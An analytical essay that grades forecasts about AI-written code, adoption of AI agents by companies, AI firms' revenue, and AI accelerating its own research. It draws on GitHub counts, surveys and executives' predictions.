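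Other companies' figures are hard to compare with these. Thubron lists Airbnb at 60%, Snap at over 65% and the television service Fubo at about 35%, and notes that some companies count new code, some count shipped code, and some count any AI-assisted work. The payments company Chime's share of AI-assisted code rose from 29% to 84% in four months. That jump could come largely from staff switching on a tool, since a programmer's code may count as AI-assisted from the first suggestion they accept. Companies with low shares also have little reason to announce them, so announced figures probably overstate the industry's average.

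### What outsiders can count on GitHub

GitHub can count pull requests across companies because it hosts both public and private code. It published its annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), on 28 October. The Japanese technology site @IT gives the report's main series, in which pull requests that began as an AI agent's draft rose from 17% of the total in March 2026 to over 40% in September. The count excludes spam and pull requests from GitHub's own staff and identifiable bots.

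The agents' share of lines may well be higher than their share of pull requests, since about 87% of their pull requests changed more than one file, against 79% of the others. Counting only merged pull requests would barely change the agents' share. In September, people merged 90% of the agents' pull requests within two weeks and about 86% of the rest, so if agents wrote 40% of all pull requests, they wrote 41% of the merged ones. In February, the agents' merge rate was slightly lower than that of the rest, at 83%.

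The share also varies by programming language. GitHub detected AI involvement in 40% to 44% of merged pull requests in TypeScript, Python and Rust, but in only 21% to 34% of those in Java, C# and C++. The last three are common in older corporate systems, so a forecast about all code based on new web projects is likely to be too high.

The total number of pull requests also grew quickly. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka tsunamisi GitHub’ı vurdu*, a Turkish report that cites The Information, puts agents' monthly pull requests at about 4 million in September 2025 and over 17 million in March 2026. In September 2026 there were 110 million. Together with the two percentages, these figures imply that other pull requests rose from about 83 million in March to roughly 135 to 165 million in September. If they had stayed at 83 million, the same number of agent pull requests would have made up 57% of the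 total instead of just over 40%, so a forecast of agents' share also has to forecast how many pull requests humans make.

Some of those other pull requests presumably came from agents that GitHub failed to detect. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) describes many agents as "silent", because they change code under the developer's own name and leave no mark. Researchers without access to GitHub's internal data can detect only the agents that do leave a mark. *Agentic Much?* (2026) looked for such marks in 128,018 projects and estimated that 22.2% to 28.7% of the projects had adopted coding agents by 21 February 2026. A project with a single agent commit among thousands could count as an adopter, so the share of code written by agents was probably much lower.

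The follow-up paper, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), found adoption more than twice as high in projects that started after 29 August 2025. Part of the difference may come from the selection rules. A project needed at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code to qualify, and a young project reaches those numbers much sooner with an agent. Still, @IT reports that new projects have produced about 55% of all commits since June, so AI's share of GitHub commits can rise even if developers on older projects don't change how they work.

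### Classifiers

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing marks by using a classifier, which estimates from the code itself whether AI wrote it. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) trained a neural network to distinguish Python functions from 2018, before capable code generators existed, from AI-written functions made to resemble them. When applied to functions that GitHub users had created or substantially changed, the classifier showed that newcomers to GitHub used AI for 41% of their code and the most experienced developers for 28%. Nolan cites a January 2026 study of Python functions in the journal *Science* that put the AI share at about 29% in the United States and lower elsewhere. The code studied must be older than that, so these results describe roughly the period of Amodei's forecast, not the present.

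A classifier that wrongly flags a tenth of human-written functions would report an AI share of 10% in a year when AI wrote nothing. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) ran a detector over well-known projects and found that the code flagged as probably AI-written became less common over the years in most of them, which is a strange result if the detector was finding AI. Most of the flagged code was tests. In five projects, nearly all the flagged code contained stretches that closely matched other code, so the detector may partly have been picking up repetition. The Python study behind the 28% and 41% used a different detector, and training it on code from 2018 or earlier gave it a firmer basis for recognising human code. Still, the study's estimates could easily be off by several percentage points.

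### Amodei's 90%

Amodei made the best-known forecast of this kind at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, reports that he expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months, which means by September 2025 at the latest. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He didn't specify whose code he meant, and the grade depends on that:

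| Whose code | Best evidence | 90% by September 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | About 29% of Python functions in the US | No |
| Anthropic's merged lines | About 50% in October 2025 | No |
| Merged lines in some Anthropic teams | Around 90% in a minority of teams | Yes |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% | Possibly |

In its plain sense, "the code" means everyone's code, and on that reading his prediction was far too high. Six months after his deadline, agents were starting only 17% of pull requests on GitHub.

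In an autumn 2025 interview with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, Amodei said the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether AI was really writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei answered that this held for many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research concludes that the forecast failed for the company as a whole. This conclusion relies on an estimate of 50%, which outsiders can't check because it draws partly on private conversations with Anthropic's staff. But Amodei's own figure of "70, 80, 90%" in September also suggests that the share was below 90%, since he would have had little reason to mention 70% otherwise.

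Redwood Research interprets Amodei's "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance of success within six months. Because the prediction failed, it gets a Brier score of 0.42 and a log loss of 1.5 bits, worse than the 0.25 and 1 bit for a 50% forecast. The writer thinks he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, which implies a forecast slightly below 30%. But he hadn't published a number beforehand, so this is a reconstruction.

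Amodei's forecast looks somewhat better when compared with a forecast of no change. Suppose AI wrote 3% of Anthropic's merged code at the start of 2025 and 50% in October. A no-change forecast would have missed by 47 percentage points and Amodei's by 40. The difference is larger in odds, where his forecast was too high by a factor of 9 and the no-change forecast was too low by a factor of about 32. He correctly predicted an enormous rise but overestimated how far the share would get in six months.

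Redwood Research expected the share of code written by AI to reach 90% in 9 to 15 months, between December 2025 and June 2026. If Rao's "90%-plus" is right, it did. If the written figure of "over 80%" means about 80%, the ratio of AI-written to other code had quadrupled in the seven months since October. At that rate, the share would have reached 90% around September 2026, eighteen months after the forecast, or three times Amodei's upper limit. Anthropic has not published a later figure for merged code that would settle the question.

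Amodei's twelve-month statement is harder to grade because he said "may". A photo caption in Fore's article drops that word and says he predicted that AI will write all code within a year. If he had said "will", he would have been wrong, because in early 2026 AI was writing 70% to 90% of the code at Anthropic and much less at most companies. Some engineers, including Cherny, had stopped writing code by hand, but Amodei was talking about code worldwide.

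GitHub's series gives a rough idea of how early he was about code in general. The odds that an agent had started a given pull request more than tripled between March and September 2026. If they keep growing at that rate, agents will start about 68% of pull requests in March 2027 and 90% in late 2027. His forecast of three to six months would then have been about two years early. However, two data points are a weak basis for extending any trend, and AI's share of lines of code could reach 90% sooner.

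### Krishna's 20 to 30%

Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, disagreed with Amodei in the same week. He said at the SXSW festival that AI could write more like 20% to 30% of code, but he gave no date. If he meant the same three to six months, his forecast was accurate. The classifier result of 29% falls within his range. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave the same range in April 2025, when he said that software was writing 20% to 30% of the code in the company's repositories.

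But the forecast was easy. Google had already reported more than 25%, so Krishna was predicting almost no change, and six months was too short for that to be badly wrong outside the AI companies. He also argued that for every simple case where automation makes sense, there is an equally complicated one where it doesn't. That sounds like a claim about how far AI can go at all, rather than how soon, and 30% failed as a limit within about a year. Google reached 75%, several other companies passed half, and the share of GitHub pull requests started by agents was over 40% by September 2026.

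Krishna's forecast was much closer for 2025, but Amodei better anticipated the direction of change. An employer who planned the following summer's hiring around Amodei's number would have cut hiring too early, while Krishna's number was out of date as a long-term ceiling by spring 2026.

### SemiAnalysis on Claude Code

SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and AI companies, made a more precise forecast. On 5 February 2026, O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos wrote in *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* that Claude Code was the author of 4% of public commits on GitHub. They expected its share of all daily commits to exceed 20% by the end of 2026. Unlike most executives' forecasts, this one specifies a product, a unit, a threshold and a deadline. The newest counts are from 1 December, so they can't show whether the forecast is right about 31 December.

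O'Laughlin and colleagues' forecast that Claude Code would reach 20% of public commits by December was reasonable when they made it. Conffab's *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) reports counts by the software developer Paul Kinlan. In the week of 29 September 2025, Claude Code accounted for 180,000 of 27.7 million public commits, or 0.7%. In the week of 16 March 2026, it accounted for 2.6 million of 57.8 million, or 4.5%. The odds that a commit came from Claude Code had grown about sevenfold in 24 weeks. Going from 4% to 20% takes a sixfold increase in those odds, so at the rate in Kinlan's counts, Claude Code would have passed 20% in early July.

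By commits, it now looks very unlikely to get there. Claude Code adds a line to the commits it helps write, and several groups search GitHub for that line:

| Week | Commits with Claude's mark | Count by |
|---|---|---|
| Late September 2025 | 0.18 million | Kinlan, in Conffab |
| Mid-March 2026 | 2.6 million | Kinlan, in Conffab |
| Late July 2026 | 4.1 million | *The AI coding tool index* (2026), by LangPop |
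| Late October 2026 | 11.5 million | Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) |
| Late November 2026 | 3.8 million | Amplifying |

The last two rows can't both be right. They show commits falling by two thirds in a month, which is hard to reconcile with Claude-marked pull requests rising from 1.6 to 1.9 million a week over the same period. GitHub's search gives only approximate totals for large queries. LangPop ran one search twice within seconds and got about 9.5 million and then 11 million, and Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) warns of swings of 30% to 40% between runs.

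Even the higher count is probably far too low for the forecast to be right. 11.5 million commits a week would be 20% of public commits only if the total were 57.5 million or less, which is slightly fewer than Kinlan counted in March, and commits have grown rapidly since. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* puts monthly commits, public and private together, at 1.4 billion in April, 2.9 billion in August and 7.4 billion in September. Claude Code's share is between 3% and 10% if public commits have only doubled since March, and between 1% and 4% if they have grown as fast as GitHub's total did from April to September.

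These are shares of commits with a visible mark. The true share is higher, because users can turn the mark off and squash merging, which combines several commits into one, can remove it. But O'Laughlin and colleagues' 4% closely matches Kinlan's count of marks, so it was presumably also a count of marks, and the outcome should be measured the same way.

The forecast looks much more accurate when measured by pull requests. Amplifying found Claude's mark on 17.5% of all public pull requests created on 30 November, close to the 20% threshold. In October, agents had marked 30.1% of public pull requests across 32 programming languages. Claude Code accounted for 73% to 90% of the marked ones, depending on the language, or 22% to 27% of the total. That range is above the threshold, but it doesn't show that the forecast was right, because the forecast was about commits.

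The pull-request counts are also unsteady. In Amplifying's samples of recent public pull requests, the share with agent marks fell from 32.5% in late September to 21% in early November and 17.8% at the start of December. Those drops are too large to be sampling error in nearly 2,000 pull requests. A broken signal may partly explain them. The weekly count for GitHub's Copilot agent fell from about 13,000 in late October to 170 in late November, and the count for Google's agent Jules fell from about 27,000 to 9. Amplifying treats Copilot's decline as real, which is hard to believe because @IT reports that use of Copilot's cloud agent had more than tripled over the year to September. But Claude Code makes up nearly all of the December sample, so neither agent can account for much of the fall.

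### Other dated forecasts by executives

In April 2026 Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, wrote that the site was handling 275 million commits a week, compared with 1 billion in all of 2025. Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) quotes his projection of 14 billion for the year if growth stayed linear, though he expected it to be faster. He was right, as the monthly figures for April, August and September alone add up to 11.7 billion, and if May, June and July each at least matched April, the total passed 14 billion before October.

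Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2025 that during the year an AI agent would become able to code and solve problems about as well as a good mid-level engineer. Fore reports the remark but gives no way to test it, and there doesn't seem to be one. High scores on SWE-bench Verified aren't enough to show that the prediction came true, because mid-level engineers also decide what to build and maintain it for years.

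When Cherny described his own work in January 2026, he also said that most of the industry would see similar figures "in the coming months", with some companies taking longer than others. If "similar" means the 70% to 90% that Anthropic's spokesperson gave, two of the nine other companies with recent figures in Thubron's list had clearly reached it by spring: Google with 75% and Chime with 84%. GitHub's 40% in September suggests that most of the industry was still well short after eight months. Cherny's prediction could still prove right, but it deserves little credit for timing because he set no deadline.

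Nolan reports that Amodei made a new forecast the same month at the World Economic Forum in Davos, saying the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI handling most or all of software engineering from start to finish. This is a much stronger claim than the forecast that AI would write 90% of the code, because software engineering also includes deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what breaks. The six months ended in July 2026, and OpenAI's October success rates suggest that AI was well short of this even then. The twelve months end in January 2027.

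## Have autonomous agents spread as fast as predicted?

Autonomous agents have spread very quickly on GitHub, as the growth in their pull requests shows. Predictions about agents in other kinds of work are harder to check, because a company can say it "uses agents" whether one employee has tried one or a whole department depends on them.

### From a first try to a profit

Suppose an insurance company wants an agent to handle claims. Someone in the claims department tries one on a few old cases. If the results look good, the company runs a pilot, in which the agent handles real claims in one office for three months. It then scales the agent, making it part of normal work in every claims office. A clerk may still approve each payment, so letting the agent pay small claims without approval is a separate decision. The company makes money from the agent only if the savings from less staff time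 and fewer errors exceed the cost of running it.

Far fewer companies scale agents than try them. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. The table compares their answers with those from mid-2025. "Large" companies are those with annual revenue of at least $1 billion.

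| Use of agents | Large, 2025 | Large, 2026 | Smaller, 2025 | Smaller, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 27% | 42% | 41% |
| Experimenting or piloting | 43% | 33% | 37% | 37% |
| Scaling in at least one business function | 27% | 40% | 21% | 22% |

With the two groups combined, about 64% of organisations were at least experimenting with agents in 2026, up from 62% a year earlier, and about 29% were scaling them, up from 23%. The share scaling agents did not exceed 12% in any one function. In software engineering it was 10% overall but 31% at technology companies.

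Most of the growth came from large organisations that had already been trying agents. The share of large organisations with no agents fell by only three percentage points, while the share scaling agents rose by 13. A forecaster would therefore have seen almost no change in how many companies had tried agents, but growth of nearly half in how many large companies were scaling them.

These figures don't show how often the agents act without approval or how much profit they bring in. In 2026, 37% of respondents said AI of any kind had added to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and people interested in AI may be more likely to answer its surveys, so all these shares could be too high for companies in general. The changes from year to year are probably more reliable than the shares themselves.

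### Altman's prediction for 2025

In *Reflections*, Sam Altman (2025) wrote in January that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change what companies produce. As chief executive of OpenAI, which sells agents, he had a commercial reason to encourage that expectation. His forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because he wrote "may" and "the first" could mean agents at two or three companies.

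The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger marks Altman's prediction as missed in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). That is fair if he meant companies in general. The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, published a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Klement reports in *High hopes* that 69% of the firms used AI, but according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), 89% said it had not affected their productivity from 2023 to 2025. The average effect was a 0.29% gain in sales per employee. If all of that came from the other 11% of firms, their average gain was about 2.6% over three years.

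The survey covers every kind of AI, so the comparison is inexact. But agents were only part of the AI these firms used, so agents alone are unlikely to have had a large effect on the average firm.

If Altman meant only a few companies, he was probably right. AI was writing about half of Anthropic's merged code by October 2025, and much of that presumably came from Claude Code. For a software company, that is a material change in how it makes its product, though the figure doesn't measure how much more the company produced.

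Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in July 2026 that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. His remark is somewhat more credible because he had a commercial reason to say the opposite. Shivam reports in *AI in 2026* that two months later Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for sending emails and booking travel. But Zuckerberg was talking about how good agents had become, and companies can adopt agents faster or slower than the technology improves.

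### Deloitte on pilots and deployment

The consulting firm Deloitte, which also sells advice on using agents, made a more precise prediction. In its article on agents, it predicted that 25% of companies using generative AI would launch "pilots or proofs of concept" in 2025, and that 50% would do so in 2027. In the press release announcing its forecasts on 19 November 2024, Deloitte (2024) gave the same percentages but said that the companies would "deploy" agents. A reader of the press release would expect a quarter of these companies to have agents in regular use in 2025, but the article predicted only tests.

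The 25% forecast was too low for pilots. Deloitte found in its own 2025 study of technology trends that 38% of organisations were piloting agents and another 30% were exploring them. The forecast and the 38% figure are nearly comparable, although the forecast covered only companies that use generative AI. In McKinsey's survey for the same year, Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) found that 62% of respondents' organisations were at least experimenting with agents, but this figure is less comparable because it includes companies that had not yet reached the pilot stage.

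The 25% forecast for deployment was almost exactly right. The Montana Standard reports that 23% of organisations in the 2025 McKinsey survey were scaling an agent system. About 88% of the organisations used AI, so about 26% of AI users were scaling agents. The comparison is rough because a company can deploy an agent in one office without scaling it, and because McKinsey finished its survey in July, five months before the end of the year.

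The choice between "pilot" and "deploy" will matter again for Deloitte's 2027 forecast of 50%. If the use of agents keeps growing as it did between the two McKinsey surveys, about 60% of large organisations and 24% of smaller ones will be scaling them at the end of 2027. That is about 37% of all organisations, or just over 40% of those that use AI. The forecast would then be too high for deployment overall, although large organisations would have passed 50%.

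Surveys can be as unclear as forecasts. In another survey, Deloitte reported that 42% of leaders said their organisations had "tested or deployed" agents and that 43% had deployed them across more than one function. Everyone in the second group has also deployed agents, so the figures make sense only if the first group excludes them. In that case, 85% had at least tested agents, which would not be surprising because Deloitte surveyed 501 leaders who were already involved in their organisation's plans for agents. Only 15% said they had scaled up systems in which several agents work together.

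Deloitte (2025) predicted that "as many as 75%" of companies may invest in agents by the end of 2026. This forecast is hard to prove wrong, because "as many as" makes 75% an upper limit, "may" allows for anything below it, and buying one subscription counts as investing. The nearest measure is the 2026 McKinsey survey, in which 64% of organisations were at least experimenting with agents. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a company can experiment with a free tool without investing, or invest before it starts experimenting.

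### Gartner on software and cancelled projects

Gartner, a firm that sells research and advice to technology buyers, published several forecasts about agents in the summer of 2025. In June, Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits or poor risk control. The press release with this prediction also advertised a client report on avoiding such failures and a series of conferences. Gartner therefore gains when companies worry that their agent projects will fail, as well as when they start new ones.

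Nobody can score this forecast until the end of 2027, and it will be difficult even then because there is no public list of agent projects and companies often let pilots lapse without announcing it. The forecast is also less pessimistic than it sounds. According to Deloitte's 2024 article, only 30% of generative AI pilots reach full production. If agent projects did no better, 70% would not reach full production, so a cancellation rate of just over 40% could mean that agents were doing unusually well.

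Gartner's forecasts about software depend heavily on the definition of an agent. In its June press release, Gartner predicted that 33% of business applications would include agentic AI by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024. In August Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% would have "task-specific" agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. The second forecast is higher and has an earlier deadline, so the two are consistent only if many products with task-specific agents don't count as agentic.

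If relabelled products count as agents, software companies could reach the predicted 40% largely by changing their marketing. Gartner itself complains that vendors relabel chatbots and simple automation as agents, and estimates that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents offer real ones. Gartner also sells advice on strategy, so it had a commercial interest in warning software executives, in its August press release, that they had three to six months to settle their strategy for agents or risk falling behind.

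The McKinsey and Census surveys don't directly test either software forecast, because they count organisations and Gartner was counting applications. If a popular office program gains an agent, thousands of companies get access to it, but the number of applications with an agent rises by only one.

Gartner predicted that agentic AI would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from none in 2024. Whether this comes true depends on what counts as a decision. Suppose an office worker makes 50 decisions a day and an agent sorts ten of her emails. If each sorted email counts, the agent makes 17% of the 60 decisions, which meets the forecast even though her work has barely changed. If only decisions that cost money count, the agent's share might be zero.

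Agents still seem to need a lot of supervision on longer tasks, judging by how often people at OpenAI had to step in. Those were research tasks, though, which are much harder than most everyday decisions, so the two aren't directly comparable.

### What firms predicted about themselves

The US Census Bureau has a more careful measure, although it covers all AI and not just agents. Every two weeks it asks a representative sample of American businesses whether they use AI and whether they expect to in six months. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to be using it six months later.

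The survey asks firms about both planned and actual AI use, and TechInformed describes a July 2026 working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared the two. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to rise by more than 25% within six months, but it rose by 14%. Later forecasts were much more accurate. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI in six months, and slightly more than 21% were. The Federal Reserve (2026) also found that plans closely matched actual use in the first half of 2025, when about 9% of firms had planned to use AI by June.

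The jump from 9% to about 20% in a year is misleading, though. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI in producing goods or services. It then broadened the question to any business function, so firms that use AI only to write advertisements or sort job applications also count.

The new wording seems to have had a large effect. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used the old question to estimate that 11% of workers were at firms using AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which used the new question between November 2025 and January 2026, gives 32%. Use can hardly have tripled within weeks, so most of the difference must come from how the surveys measured it. Forecasts made before the change shouldn't be scored against figures from after it.

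The Census survey found that about 20% of American firms use any AI, while 29% of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations that are scaling agents. Both figures can be right, because the Census Bureau counts every firm once and most firms are small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI, against 18% of firms overall. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* adds that AI use grew between December and May among firms with at least 20 employees, but not significantly among smaller ones.

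Most small firms that use AI don't use agents. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 American small-business owners who had taken part in its training programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI, far above the Census figure, so this group is clearly unusual. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that only 18% used agents, apparently of those who use AI. That would be about 15% of the whole group, while most of the others relied on ordinary chatbots.

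Forecasters have underestimated how much people use AI, which is a separate question from how many firms have it. According to Todd, most respondents on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Both figures use the same measure, but it includes any task AI assisted with, whether an agent did all of it or a chatbot answered one question.

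Firms were much worse at predicting what AI would do to their workforce. In the 2025 McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their total number of employees within a year. In 2026, only 14% said it had. The questions match, and the 552 people who answered both surveys show the same pattern. Even so, 39% of the 2026 respondents expect cuts in the next year. If they overestimate by the same proportion as the previous year's respondents, about 17% will report cuts.

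The difference makes sense because a firm can start using AI just by deciding to. To cut jobs, it needs the technology to work well enough to replace people, which managers can't determine in advance.

### Revenue and public concern in 2025

The income of AI companies is another sign of how much people use AI, and it is easier to measure than the number of agents. The AI Digest survey, whose benchmark forecasts turned out fairly well, also asked about run-rate revenue, which is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. A further question asked how many Americans would name computers or technological progress as the country's most important problem. Epoch AI gives these results for the end of 2025:

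| Question | Figure when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

The respondents generally expected fast AI progress, yet actual revenue was 1.9 times their median forecast. Too many of their intervals also missed the outcome, but all 111 intervals were for the same figure, so the misses count as a single shared miss.

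Old data caused part of the error. The $4.7 billion that respondents saw included a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, but by December, OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated starting point explains roughly half of the error, measured as a ratio. Revenue also grew faster than people expected. Many respondents wrote that they were extending growth of two to three times a year, but it grew 4.8 times.

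Some respondents may also have forecast total revenue for 2025 by mistake. If run-rate revenue grew smoothly from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, the companies earned about $15 billion that year, which is very close to the median forecast, though probably by coincidence. The figures in the survey were run-rate figures, and of the 33 explanations that Epoch AI read, nine clearly referred to run-rate revenue and only two to the full year.

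By contrast, forecasters overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of people polled would give this answer, more than three times the actual share of about 0.6%. The no-change baseline of about 0.4% would have been closer. Some forecasters predicted more than 5% because they thought AI would cause job losses and worry people about safety. Epoch AI suspects that many others picked a round number.

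The poll question is also a poor measure of how much people worry about AI, because someone who is very worried about it may still name the cost of living as the country's most important problem. Concern could therefore rise a great deal before many people named AI, and a forecaster who correctly predicted growing concern could still get this question badly wrong.

### Revenue forecasts for 2026

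Todd reports that the superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue run-rate of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even the AI 2027 scenario was too low, with a run-rate of $38 billion for its largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

Todd's own median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which may turn out too high. If revenue kept growing as fast as it did between December 2025 and July, it would reach about $230 billion by then. In October, Todd said the revenue forecast was the only one of his forecasts that might have been too optimistic, which suggests he expected growth to slow.

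These figures all include ordinary chatbot subscriptions, so none of them measures revenue from agents alone. Deloitte's 2026 predictions cite an estimate that the market for agents will be $8.5 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic would have passed the 2026 figure by July if agents brought in a tenth of their revenue. The comparison is rough, because the estimate covers a year's sales and leaves unclear which products count as agents. But if coding agents count, the estimate was very probably too low.

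### Why revenue can grow faster than adoption

Adoption surveys count customers, while revenue also depends on how much each customer spends:

$$\text{Revenue} = \text{number of customers} \times \text{average spending per customer}$$

Suppose 180 out of 1,000 firms each spend $1,000 a month on AI, for a total of $180,000. A year later, 20 more firms are running agents all day at $35,000 a month each, while the original 180 spend the same as before. Adoption has risen from 18% to 20%, but monthly AI revenue has grown nearly fivefold, to $880,000.

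Actual spending seems similarly uneven. Among the AI users in Goldman Sachs's survey of small businesses, 73% used free tools or spent less than $100 a month, while 28% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations spent more than a tenth of their technology budget on AI. Agents can use far more computing than chatbots because they work through many steps for each request. Michael Chui, one of the McKinsey researchers, says that prices for a given amount of AI output have fallen but use has grown faster, particularly in software development and complex reasoning. A company's bill can therefore rise even as prices fall.

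Mint's article on flat adoption argued from the Census figures that demand for AI looked "surprisingly flimsy" three years after the boom began. The old Census question may well have shown a real pause in the number of firms using AI to make their products. But AI companies' revenue more than tripled in the following months, so the pause was a bad guide to how much customers would spend.

High revenue from agents doesn't mean that customers are making money from them. A company may pay for agents because it expects them to become useful, or because its competitors have them. In the 2026 McKinsey survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but the share reporting any effect on profits had not risen. Part of the benefit may appear as lower spending on other software: 32% said their organisations had decided against buying at least one piece of software because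 they could build it themselves with coding agents.

Revenue that depends on a few heavy users can fall quickly too. If the 20 firms in the example halve their use of agents, revenue falls by 40% while adoption stays at 20%. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said running costs had already made their organisations limit their use of AI. The organisations that gained most from AI were about three times as likely as the others to have limited coding agents for this reason. Still, 60% of respondents expect their organisations to spend more on AI over the next year. The budgets of the heaviest users are therefore a better guide to 2027 revenue than the number of firms that have tried an agent.

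## Has AI sped up its own development as forecast?

AI companies use AI to build better AI, so each good model could make the next one arrive sooner. In July, two METR researchers introduced their paper on the economics of this effect (METR, 2026). AI's capabilities have grown rapidly for five years, and the researchers want to know whether to expect that growth to accelerate. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that the company had not reached this point in June 2026, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

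### From code to progress

A company can report a very high share of AI-written code while its models improve only slightly faster. Suppose AI writes 90% of a researcher's code. She still has to decide what she wants, explain it and check the result, so her coding goes three times as fast rather than ten. This factor of 3 is the uplift on coding. If coding used to take 40% of her time and nothing else gets faster, the uplift on her research as a whole is

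$$\frac{1}{0.6+0.4/3}\approx 1.36$$

Suppose half of AI progress comes from research and half from using more computing power. If everyone's research goes 1.36 times as fast and computing power grows as before, AI progress is only 1.18 times as fast. The same company could therefore truthfully announce 90%, 3, 1.36 or 1.18.

In actual companies, researchers can switch to projects that need a lot of code, which raises the uplift on research, but they also have to wait for experiments to run, which lowers it. AI Futures Project reports that Anthropic's technical staff reported a median coding uplift of 2 in a survey, and argues that this implies an uplift of much less than 2 for AI software research because computing power is limited. In a discussion of the 90% code forecast, Redwood Research guessed that engineers with AI writing that share of their code would be less than twice as productive,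 since AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

### How AI 2027 did in its first year

AI 2027 made dated predictions for several of these quantities. The group behind it graded the predictions for 2025 by estimating a pace for each, where 1 means on schedule.

| Quantity | AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| 80% time horizon for coding | Two different curves, because of an error | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
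| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Uplift on AI software research | A rise during 2025 | By the end of 2025, about where the group had first thought it started |
| Computing power | Continued growth | Mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the largest training run |

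The SWE-bench prediction required the score to rise 13 percentage points, from 72% to 85%. It actually rose 2.5 points, about a fifth of the predicted gain, or 16% of it when measured in log-odds. The best score was still below 85% at the end of the year.

However, the starting figure may have been too high. It is very close to OpenAI's 71.7% for o3, which the organisers of the AI Digest survey had rejected. If AI 2027 used that figure, models made more real progress than the grade suggests. The forecast of 85% was still 10.5 points too high.

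Task length has two grades because the group mistakenly published a curve in April 2025 that didn't match its own model's predictions. The 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model in which events move at AI 2027's speed, but 0.66 times as fast as on the published curve. The 1.04 figure is the better test of the model, but 0.66 is the fairer grade for the forecast readers were given, since they had only the published curve in 2025.

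The grade for research uplift is also hard to interpret. The group lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025, which also lowered its estimates for the end of the year. Suppose it had first estimated an uplift of 1.1 for January and predicted 1.3 for December, then decided the true values were 1.0 and 1.1. AI would have become more useful during the year, but the December value would be no higher than the original January estimate.

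In February 2026, the group estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Different ways of averaging the categories gave 58% to 66%, while the mean of the individual predictions was 75%. The group later raised its estimate to about 75%, and then to a range of 70% to 90%. At that pace, the step from full coding automation to superintelligence would begin between March and October 2027.

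AI Futures Project thinks most of what the scenario AI 2027 described for 2025 happened on schedule. In the scenario, companies advertised agents as personal assistants, but few people went on to use them. The group cites ChatGPT agent as a real example, which OpenAI introduced in July 2025 with a demonstration of booking a trip. The scenario also described coding agents that worked more like employees and took instructions through office chat programs. Coding agents did become more autonomous, but the group doubts that people used them much through those programs.

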